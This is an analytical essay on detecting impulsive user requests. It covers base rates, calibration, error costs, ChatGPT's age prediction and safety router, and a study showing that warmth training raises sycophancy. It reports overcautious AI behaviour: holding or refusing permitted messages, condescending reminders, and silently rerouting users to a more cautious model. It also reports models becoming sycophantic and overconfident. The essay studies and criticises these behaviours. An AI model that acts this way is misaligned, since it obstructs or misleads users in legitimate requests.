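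*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 cases in which a user's stored memories conflict. In each case, a model receives 8 to 11 relevant memories about an invented person, six distracting ones, and an ordinary request that leaves out the fact needed to settle the conflict. The person's preference depends on the situation in 193 cases, and different sources disagree in 227. In the other 121, the person keeps switching, for example by taking up an exercise routine, dropping it and trying again.

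No single answer is correct, so two AI judges rated each reply from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. The five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worst on people who switch. They averaged 10.1 to 10.8 out of 20 on these cases, depending on the judge, and about 15 when preferences depended on the situation.

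On people who switch, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but 0.7 to 1.0 for matching their confidence to the evidence and about 0.7 for asking a useful question. They could recount the changes of mind accurately but then give advice as though the latest one would last. An assistant that did this at 1:40 would mention March, April, June and July correctly and still send the message.

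The scores partly reflect the rubric, which rewards questions and hedged advice that some real users would find tiresome. The people were invented, so nobody could check what they did next. But simply trusting the latest memory is clearly inadequate for someone who has switched views four times, because the latest view probably won't last either.

Memory systems can also lose the conflict before the model sees it. Yang and colleagues fed the same histories, written out as conversations, to four systems that extract and store facts about users. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0%, and MemOS in 46.2%.

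This could be worse than having no memory. If the system stores "wants to end the friendship" in March and June but loses the reconciliations, a user who keeps changing their mind will look exactly like the nurse. The assistant would then treat their request as considered, when the full history would suggest caution. A builder who wants to use history this way needs to store reversals and dates along with wishes, although keeping more of people's private lives has its own drawbacks.

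### What deleted posts can teach

The largest records of people retracting what they wrote come from Twitter. Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2013), in *I Wish I Didn't Say That!*, collected 75 million tweets from January 2012 and tried to predict which would be deleted by the end of February. About 3% were deleted. They report F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
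| Everything | 27.0 |
| The author's identity alone | 12.2 |
| The words alone | 10.9 |
| Social features, such as number of followers | 3.8 |
| None (predict that every tweet will be deleted) | 6.0 |

The author's identity was slightly more useful than the text for predicting whether a tweet would be deleted, since some people delete often and others almost never do. Swearing raised the chance of deletion only from 3.09% to 3.73% in English tweets. In early tests, adding the hour and the author's time zone didn't improve the predictions. Petrović and colleagues think the author's identity and the words already carried that information, because people write different things late at night.

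Bhattacharya and colleagues did find that deleted tweets were more likely than other tweets to have been posted between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. The two results are compatible, because the hour can be related to deletion and still add nothing to a prediction that already uses the text and the author. An assistant normally has both.

Bhattacharya and colleagues reported a much higher F1 of 0.78, or 78 on the scale above, using tweets from August 2015. Most of the difference comes from their test data, which had 200,000 deleted tweets and 200,000 that users had kept. Half of the tweets were therefore deleted, compared with about 3% for Petrović and colleagues. With an even split, predicting that every tweet will be deleted gives an F1 of 0.67. When Bhattacharya and colleagues reran the earlier method on their own data, it scored 0.615, which is better than its original 0.27 but worse than that 0.67.

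We can also estimate how the newer classifier would do if deletions were rare. On the balanced set, it caught 76.5% of deleted tweets with a precision of 79.6%, so it wrongly flagged about 19.6% of the tweets people kept. If 32 of 1,000 tweets were deleted, it would flag about 24 of them and 190 of the others. Its precision would be 11% and its F1 about 0.20, lower than the 0.27 from 2013. This comparison isn't fair, because a builder could make the newer classifier stricter, and the earlier data included every language and some spam. But the difference between the F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.78 is not evidence that predicting deletions had become easier.

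The balanced set contained equal numbers of deleted and kept tweets from each author, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by identifying people who delete a lot. Yet removing information about the author, such as the age of the account and the number of tweets so far, hurt its performance more than removing anything else. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that these details reflect personality. In this design, a fixed trait could help only by changing how the classifier interprets a particular tweet, much as a personal baseline does. But the number of tweets so far rises with every post, so the classifier may instead have learned to recognise periods when someone was deleting a lot.

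A more basic problem is that people delete tweets for reasons other than regret. Twitter had no edit button, so people who spotted a typo had to delete the tweet and post it again. Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for a similar tweet among the author's next three, found one for 14.45% of deletions, and excluded those deletions. Petrović and colleagues counted such corrections as deletions, along with tweets that vanished because the author had made their account private or lost it.

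After removing the corrections, Bhattacharya and colleagues had three graduate students read 100 deleted tweets and 100 kept ones and judge whether the author might regret each. A majority said yes for 16 of the deleted tweets and 6 of the kept ones. Either most regret doesn't show in the text, or most of the deletions had nothing to do with regret. We can't tell which from the study, because nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets. In both cases, a system trained on deletions would learn much more about people's habits than about which messages they regret sending.

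The deleted tweets also contained more anger and swearing, but they had slightly more causal, insight and tentative words too. Bhattacharya and colleagues take these words as a sign that people had written the deleted tweets more carefully.

Online gambling companies face a similar problem but have much richer records, including every deposit, bet and login. Some treat late-night play as one warning sign among many. Researchers often train models on such data to predict *self-exclusion*, when a customer asks the company to bar them. Percy and colleagues did this in "Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion" (2016). Self-exclusion is a better label than a deleted tweet because the customer has deliberately asked for limits on their future behaviour. But many people with serious gambling problems never self-exclude, and some who do are taking a precaution before they have a problem.

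These models also estimate whether an account is heading for harm over weeks or months, not whether a single decision is rash. Gamblers can lose money they can't afford through bets they have planned all week, and a customer with no gambling problem can place one silly bet after midnight. An assistant that used the same method could perhaps identify users who often regret what they send, but it would still need evidence about the current request, such as the nurse's question about kind endings in April.

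## Combining the signals and measuring the errors

The user's anger, the message's blunt wording and the late hour, 1:40 a.m., are all weak clues. To decide whether to send the message, the assistant has to combine them into a single estimate, and its builder needs to know how often that estimate will be wrong.

### From cues to a probability

The calculation starts with the base rate. Suppose that 5% of requests to send a personal message are impulsive. Nobody has measured this rate, and all the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Before reading the message, the assistant should put the odds that the request is impulsive at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

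Each cue shifts those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the cue is among impulsive requests than among considered ones. If 40% of impulsive requests are angry and 20% of considered ones are, anger has a ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule:

odds after the cues = odds before the cues × joint likelihood ratio of the cues

Suppose anger has a likelihood ratio of 2, blunt wording 1.5 and a late hour 2. If the cues are independent, their joint ratio is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. This raises the odds from 1:19 to 6:19, and the probability from 5% to 24%.

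The signals are almost certainly not independent. Independence here would mean that angry requests are no more likely than calm ones to be blunt or late, both among considered requests and among impulsive ones. But anger makes people write bluntly whether or not they have thought the matter through. The emotion and wording detectors also use the same words, so clipped sentences can raise both scores even when the writer is calm. People awake late are often tired, which can make them sound joyless and curt. The nurse's message is both late and terse because she is typing it during a ten-minute break at 1:40.

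Some invented counts show what the overlap does to the arithmetic for anger and blunt wording:

| | Angry | Blunt | Both, if independent | Both, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 impulsive requests | 400 | 300 | 120 | 240 |
| 1,000 considered requests | 200 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 |

When the cues overlap, many more requests are both angry and blunt. Their number doubles among impulsive requests but grows two and a half times among considered ones, so the pair is weaker evidence of impulsiveness. If the assistant already knows that a message is angry, bluntness multiplies the odds that it is impulsive by only 1.2. If the late hour then adds a factor of 1.25 instead of 2, the joint ratio is 3, which makes the odds 3 to 19 and the probability 14%. Treating the cues as independent would have given 24%.

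A builder with enough labelled requests can estimate how much the cues overlap instead of guessing. Logistic regression, the usual method, gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights on a logarithmic scale. Because it fits all the weights together, bluntness gets less weight if anger already explains most of its effect. The builder has to add terms for cues that change each other's meaning, such as a late hour that matters only for people who don't usually write at night.

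The assistant can include the user's history in the same way. Suppose the nurse asked in April how to end a friendship kindly, and that such a question is five times as common before considered requests as before impulsive ones. Dividing the odds that the request is impulsive by 5 lowers the estimate from 14% to about 3%, which is less than it was before the assistant read the message.

The base rate can matter just as much. With a joint ratio of 3, the estimate is 43% if the base rate is 20%, but only 3% if it is 1%. An assistant could interpret every cue correctly and still make a badly wrong estimate because it assumed the wrong base rate.

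Without any history, the nurse and the user who has just quarrelled both get an estimate of 14%. That can be a good estimate for both of them. It means that if 100 people sent messages with these features, about 14 would probably take them back.

### What happens in 10,000 requests

Most systems turn a probability into a decision by flagging every request above some cutoff. Imagine one with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, which is generous given how weak the signals are. Its results depend heavily on the base rate:

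| Base rate | Impulsive requests | Correct flags | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,425 | 22% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | 57% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 84% |

If 5% of 10,000 requests are impulsive, the system correctly flags 400 of those 500 and wrongly flags 15% of the 9,500 considered ones, or 1,425. Of its 1,825 flags, 400 are right, so almost four in five of the people it interrupts made a considered request, as the nurse did. If 1% of requests are impulsive, the proportion rises to about 19 in 20.

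Accuracy, the share of all requests that the system classifies correctly, hides this. It is about 85% at both base rates, but a system that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate at a base rate of 5% and 99% accurate at 1%.

A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but also misses more impulsive requests. To make half of its flags correct without missing more, the system would need a specificity of about 96% at a 5% base rate and about 99% at a 1% base rate. The builder would need better evidence to achieve this.

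Systems that detect people in crisis have the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares it to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects the precision of three crisis detectors at different base rates. Anyone selling a detector of impulsive requests should publish similar projections.

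### Why a balanced test set misleads

Researchers often test classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, because rare cases are hard to collect. The last row of the table shows this situation, with the imaginary system reaching a precision of 84%. A builder who reads that figure in a paper and expects the same precision on real requests could get 22% or 5% instead. Part of the apparent success in predicting deleted tweets came from using a balanced test set.

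*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of inferring whether someone in a Chinese chat is under 18 from scattered hints, such as school timetables or parental rules. The test set has 833 minors and 832 adults, so a program that labelled everyone a minor would score an F1 of 0.67. The researchers deliberately made the adults hard to distinguish from teenagers, so in that respect the test is harder than classifying ordinary users. But the dialogues are synthetic, so the results can't show how many real adults the system would misclassify.

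Zhang and colleagues also treat deciding whether to estimate someone's age as a separate problem. A single mention of school or an emotional phrase shouldn't be enough to trigger an estimate. A builder could similarly estimate reflectiveness only for kinds of request that people regret fairly often, since each flag is more likely to be right when regret is more common.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen impulsive request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen considered one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work by Saito and Rehmsmeier showing that precision-based summaries change with the base rate but ROC summaries do not. AUC can therefore mislead, because a builder could truthfully report the same AUC at base rates of 50% and 1% while precision fell from 84% to 5%.

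### Calibration

A system is *calibrated* if, among the requests to which it gives a 14% probability of being impulsive, about 14% are. A system can be calibrated without being able to tell impulsive requests from others. For example, if the base rate is 5%, a system that gives every request a probability of 5% is calibrated.

To check calibration, researchers group requests with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be impulsive. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

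calibration error = sum over groups of (share of requests in the group × gap between average score and actual share)

Suppose a system scores 900 requests as 5% likely to be impulsive, and 5% of them are. It scores another 100 as 60% likely to be impulsive, but only 20% of them are. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which looks small even though the system is very overconfident about the requests it would act on. A builder should therefore also check calibration among high scores alone.

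Language models tend to be overconfident about emotion. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) compares six open models' confidence in their yes-or-no judgments with their accuracy. Depending on the model, the average probability assigned to an answer was 92% to 99.8%, but accuracy was only 71% to 84%. When the models stated their confidence from 1 to 5 instead, several were underconfident. A builder could therefore turn an overconfident detector into an underconfident one just by changing how it is asked for its confidence.

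According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Inferring months of deliberation from 19 words is surely a hard task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, and suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. If that is right, a builder should get the estimate before the assistant starts preparing to send the message, preferably from a separate model.

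Overconfident scores can still rank requests usefully. To turn them into probabilities, a builder can take a sample of requests with reliable labels and replace each score with the share of sampled requests at that score that were labeled impulsive.

This correction works only for the base rate in the sample. Suppose a system calibrated on a balanced test set gives a message an 80% chance of being impulsive. The starting odds in that set are even, so the evidence favors impulsive by 4 to 1. If only 5% of real messages are impulsive, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%. An assistant that relied on the 80% figure would treat the message as impulsive when the user had probably thought it through.

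A score can also be well calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups. Suppose that one in six angry, blunt, late-night messages comes from a night worker, and that 4% of the night workers' messages are impulsive, compared with 16% of everyone else's. Giving every such message a 14% chance of being impulsive is then correct on average, but it is 3.5 times the actual rate for night workers.

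### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT already combines some of the same signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists how long an account has existed, the times of day when its user is typically active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people discuss. If the system estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies stronger limits on things like graphic violence and sexual role play.

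OpenAI concedes in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age. It would rather mistake an adult for a minor than the reverse, so its system treats a user as under 18 when it isn't confident or lacks information. The system by Zhang and colleagues instead classes a speaker as an adult when there isn't enough evidence, though they note that a deployed system could ask for clarification.

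The best-known error rate comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had been classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes this as the rate "at one point", so it may have changed since. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the figure. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million minors classified as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

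OpenAI hasn't published a newer figure in its main accounts of the feature. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) says the system automatically places people it estimates to be under 18 in the teen version, but gives no error rate. The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

Much less is known about adults classed as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, who were put in the teen version. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics may contribute. That is plausible, but we can't work out the error rate from complaints, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to know it.

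The missing error rate for adults can't be inferred from the 12% rate for minors, and it could easily be the more important of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT has 700 million adult users a week as well as the 100 million minors. At the reported error rate, it would correctly place 88 million minors in the teen version. If it also misclassified 10% of adults, 70 million adults would join them, and only 56% of the people in the teen version would belong there. If it misclassified 2% of adults, 86% would belong there.

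Adults can correct the mistake. If a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI emails them and shows them a prompt to verify their age. The user does this through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. One user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

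These corrections give a biased measure of the errors. They reveal a false alarm only when an adult completes the check, rather than accepting the teen version or leaving. They will reveal hardly any misses, because minors classed as adults have little reason to report the mistake. OpenAI could estimate both error rates properly by verifying the ages of a random sample of users, including those it believes are adults.

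No equivalent check exists for reflectiveness. The nurse has no document that proves she spent months on her decision, and Persona can't tell from her face, so the system has only her word for it. Age is also much more stable, so one successful check settles it permanently for an adult, whereas the nurse's next request might be impulsive even if this one isn't. ChatGPT can also build up evidence about age over months, while an assistant has to judge each request as it arrives. A builder therefore can't use the 12% to predict the error rate for impulsive requests, or to work out how to measure it.

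Age itself can be difficult to infer. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a large open model predicted people's age bracket from chat histories after the researchers removed explicit personal disclosures. It scored an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for a conventional classifier. The large model typically needed about 70% of a person's messages before its correct answers became stable. OpenAI has other signals, such as the age of the account, so its system could do much better. But the result is a reason not to expect an accurate estimate from a single conversation.

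### Counting rare conversations

To set a base rate, a builder has to count cases, and counting rare ones requires a very accurate detector. The share of requests that a detector flags includes its false alarms, so the builder has to subtract them:

base rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of considered requests that the system flags. The imaginary system flagged 18.25% of requests when the base rate was 5%. With a false-alarm rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 80%, the formula recovers that base rate. But if the builder has slightly underestimated the false-alarm rate and it is actually 18%, the same flag rate implies a base rate of only 0.4%.

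OpenAI had to deal with much rarer cases in October 2025, when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of messages also includes thoughts without a plan and implicit signs, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the estimates. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from errors alone, which is most of the figure for psychosis or mania.

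The rates also depend on whether users or messages are counted. They are 3 to 7 times higher for users, because most messages from someone in distress don't show the distress. A builder who learned that 5% of users make an impulsive request each week couldn't use 5% as the base rate for requests. If every user made 50 requests a week, and those 5% each made only one impulsive request, the base rate would be 0.1%.

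Two good detectors can also give quite different rates. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models judged whether the same 3,000 items contained a crisis. They agreed well, with pairwise kappas of 0.73 to 0.90, but Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%, so the highest rate was about one and a half times the lowest. The paper likens the crisis flag to a smoke alarm and argues that its errors "run the safe way". That argument is reasonable when a flag leads a person to check on someone who may be in danger, but much less convincing when a flag holds up the nurse's message.

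The same caution applies to the regretted actions that Sharma and colleagues found in 0.018% of Claude conversations. Their narrow 95% confidence interval, 0.016% to 0.021%, accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the count.

OpenAI also measured agreement among psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. If about half of the responses were desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

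This measures whether clinicians agree about the response, not how well they can read a user's state. Two clinicians could agree that a user is manic but disagree about what ChatGPT should have written, or approve of the same gentle response while disagreeing about whether the user was ill. They could also agree that a question was an appropriate reply to the message about the friendship without agreeing on whether the user had thought it through.

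OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in difficult test cases spread over several conversations. The update contains no new estimates of how common these conversations are, how often clinicians agree or how often the system raises a false alarm.

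The closest thing to a false-alarm test compared responses with and without the notes in everyday chats, and users had no meaningful preference between them. That is mildly reassuring, but the average preference would barely change even if the system badly misread 1 user in 1,000.

Misses also occur in practice. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. They talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on one account and 30 on another, and ChatGPT never alerted the parent. An hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also produced no alert. The tests don't give a miss rate or show whether the system failed to detect the danger or detected it but applied a stricter rule for sending alerts.

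### A protocol for testing a detector

A builder should therefore test the whole system, from the incoming message to what the user experiences. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three audio models to judge the age of children under 13 from their speech. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. During the research, one of the models was replaced by a successor that refused nearly every question about age. Another model gave answers about age limits that contradicted its own numerical estimates. A builder should therefore repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes, and check whether different forms of the same question get consistent answers.

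The builder should begin the test by running the system on a random sample of real requests from users who have agreed to take part. The system should record its estimates without interrupting anyone, since an interruption could change what people do and how they feel about it later. The builder should set the cutoff and the standard for success before seeing the results.

Users have to provide the labels, both at the time and some weeks later, and answer a separate question about the outcome. People who are embarrassed about a message may ignore the later questions, so the results should include response rates for flagged and unflagged requests.

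Testing at the natural base rate is expensive because it takes a large sample to include enough impulsive requests. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 10,000 requests contains only about 100 impulsive ones, so an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The builder can save money by following up all the flagged requests but only a random sample of the others, then weighting the results to match real traffic.

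In the 5% example, the system leaves 8,175 requests unflagged, including 100 impulsive ones that it missed. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged requests would contain about 24 of these misses. Because of sampling error, the estimated total could range from about 57 to 139 misses, which puts sensitivity between roughly 74% and 88%. That may be precise enough, but a sample of 200 would contain only two or three misses, too few for a useful estimate.

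The builder should then report sensitivity, specificity, precision and calibration for each kind of request and each group of users, including night workers, habitually blunt writers and people writing in a second language. Small groups need to be sampled more heavily. If night workers made 200 of the 10,000 requests and 5% of those 200 were impulsive, the 190 considered requests would be enough to estimate specificity to within about 5 points. But there would be only 10 impulsive requests, and if the system caught 8 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

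The system also needs to outperform simply asking, "Have you been thinking about this for a while?" Suppose that half of the people making impulsive requests answer "no", as do 5% of those making considered ones, perhaps because they misread the question. If flagged and unflagged users answer in the same way, the results for 10,000 requests at a 5% base rate would be:

| Method | People asked | Impulsive requests found | False alarms | Precision |
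|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 400 | 1,425 | 22% |
| Ask everyone | 10,000 | 250 | 475 | 34% |
| Ask 1,825 people at random | 1,825 | 46 | 87 | 34% |
| Ask only flagged users | 1,825 | 200 | 71 | 74% |

With these invented numbers, the detector is a poor way to tell who is acting on impulse but quite a good way to choose whom to ask. Asking the people it flags finds more than four times as many impulsive requests as asking the same number of people at random. The advantage would shrink if angry users were more likely to say "yes" just to get the message sent.

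Random selection is also easy to beat, so the builder should compare the detector with a plain rule, such as asking before every message that would end a relationship, with both methods asking the same number of people. The builder has to use the later follow-up as the ground truth, because using the user's immediate answer would make asking right by definition.

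## Finding out who is misread and what it costs them

With a base rate of 5%, the imaginary detector raised 1,425 false alarms and missed 100 impulsive requests. A builder can't tell from those counts whether the system does more good than harm. The two errors hurt people in different ways, and both may hurt some users more than others. An assistant can also read a user's feelings correctly and give a worse answer because of it.

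### What a false alarm costs

The nurse has ten minutes. If the assistant holds her message and asks whether she is sure, she may be back on the ward before she sees the question, and the message will wait until her next break. If the assistant refuses to send it, she can paste the text into another app. These inconveniences are small for one person on one night, but a blunt writer may face them every week.

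Condescension is harder to ignore. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes people who wanted information from ChatGPT and got reminders to "take a breath". Some wrote on Reddit that they felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Those are anecdotes, but 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI admitted its GPT-5.2 Instant model could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) presents the replacement model as a response to user feedback. These sources show that the mistake happened, but not how often.

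A false alarm can also damage the nurse's credibility. Once the system has classed her as agitated, it may give very little weight to "I'm calm, I decided this in April," since a furious person could type the same words, and if she protests, her anger score goes up. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. If a detector raises more false alarms for one group, people in that group will have much the same experience, even though the detector has no prejudice in the ordinary sense.

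Users may respond by hiding what they feel. If "I'm sick of it" leads to a delay, the nurse will probably leave it out next time. Some people already write more pleasantly than they feel, and a detector that penalises anger gives them another reason to do so. That would make the detector less accurate and make it harder for the assistant to notice when one of those people is in real trouble.

### What a miss costs

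If the assistant fails to recognize that a request is impulsive, it helps with something the user will later disown. The user fresh from the quarrel loses a friend of ten years. The friend is hurt too, although she never agreed to involve an assistant. A capable assistant can make the damage worse by turning "I'm sick of it" into three well-written paragraphs that are much harder to forgive. Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it soon afterwards.

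Misses probably produce fewer complaints than false alarms. The nurse knows at once that the assistant has interrupted her, while the other user will mostly blame themselves and may never think the assistant could have asked. A company that relies on complaints will hear too little about misses, except when the outcome is terrible.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died. One case can't show whether a different response would have saved her. But OpenAI concedes in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems have at times failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports another example, missing alerts in tests of more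 than a dozen teen accounts linked to a parent.

These failures concern people in danger, which is different from missing a rash request. But they explain why a company would accept many false alarms, and why it might be tempted to accept just as many when detecting ordinary anger.

### When the reading is right and the answer gets worse

An assistant that correctly notices a user is sad may try to be kind, and kindness can make it harder to tell people they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

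The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts the same. They trained each of the five models on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version on 1,625 questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They then repeated the questions, adding a sentence about the user's feelings, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a mistaken belief about the answer.

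| What the message contained besides the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 percentage points |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Warmth training added about 74 wrong answers per 1,000 plain questions, and 119 per 1,000 when the user was sad. The users said explicitly that they were sad, so a better emotion detector wouldn't have prevented any of those errors.

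The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on each of the four sets of questions was between 4.9 and 8.6 points, so the larger figures can only describe the worst combinations of model and condition. The preprint said the gap nearly doubled with sadness, because it compared 11.9 with a baseline of 6.8. The *Nature* version uses a baseline of 7.43, which makes the increase 60%.

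Warmth itself seems to be the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop by the smallest model, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it, but a builder who adds "be gentle if the user is upset" to an assistant's instructions should still check its answers.

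All five models are now old, and commercial developers may train for warmth more carefully. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be rare. But the researchers had thought their tests might understate the problem in another respect, because they trained the models on ordinary conversations rather than intimate ones.

The most relevant result for the message at 1:40 a.m. may be that anger made no significant difference beyond the general effect of warmth. The danger is greater if the user is sad and writes, "She's always despised me, hasn't she?" That question has no known correct answer to check a reply against, but Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also agree too readily in personal-advice scenarios. If the assistant agreed, it would have read the user's mood correctly but strengthened a belief that could end the friendship.

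### How ChatGPT rerouted emotional messages

OpenAI has tried changing which model answers when a conversation becomes emotional. In late August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his death (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*). A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with "signs of acute distress", to a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before it answers. ChatGPT would do this whichever model the user had chosen.

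Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that on 27 September a user published evidence that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". That covers far more than acute distress and would include almost any message about ending a friendship. The router judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

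It is much less certain how often the router reacted to harmless messages. The Decoder reported that in Lex's tests the router had moved harmless emotional or personal prompts, as well as questions about the model's own persona, and that other users had seen similar results. But people investigating a router choose prompts they expect to trigger it. Their tests show that it reacted to some harmless messages, though they can't show what share of ordinary messages it moved.

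Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users objected that they couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had switched models. Many were paying for a particular model. One complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose a model to suit their own tolerance for risk.

Turley replied that ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models in a similar way, and that the aim was always to give answers in line with OpenAI's published rules. The comparison is only partly convincing. A stronger model gives someone with a hard mathematics question more of what they wanted, but a more cautious model gives someone writing about a quarrel something different, because of a judgment about them that they can't see.

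In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, "we have to tolerate some false positives". *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the same month that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no such problems. He was talking about the restrictions in general, not the router alone.

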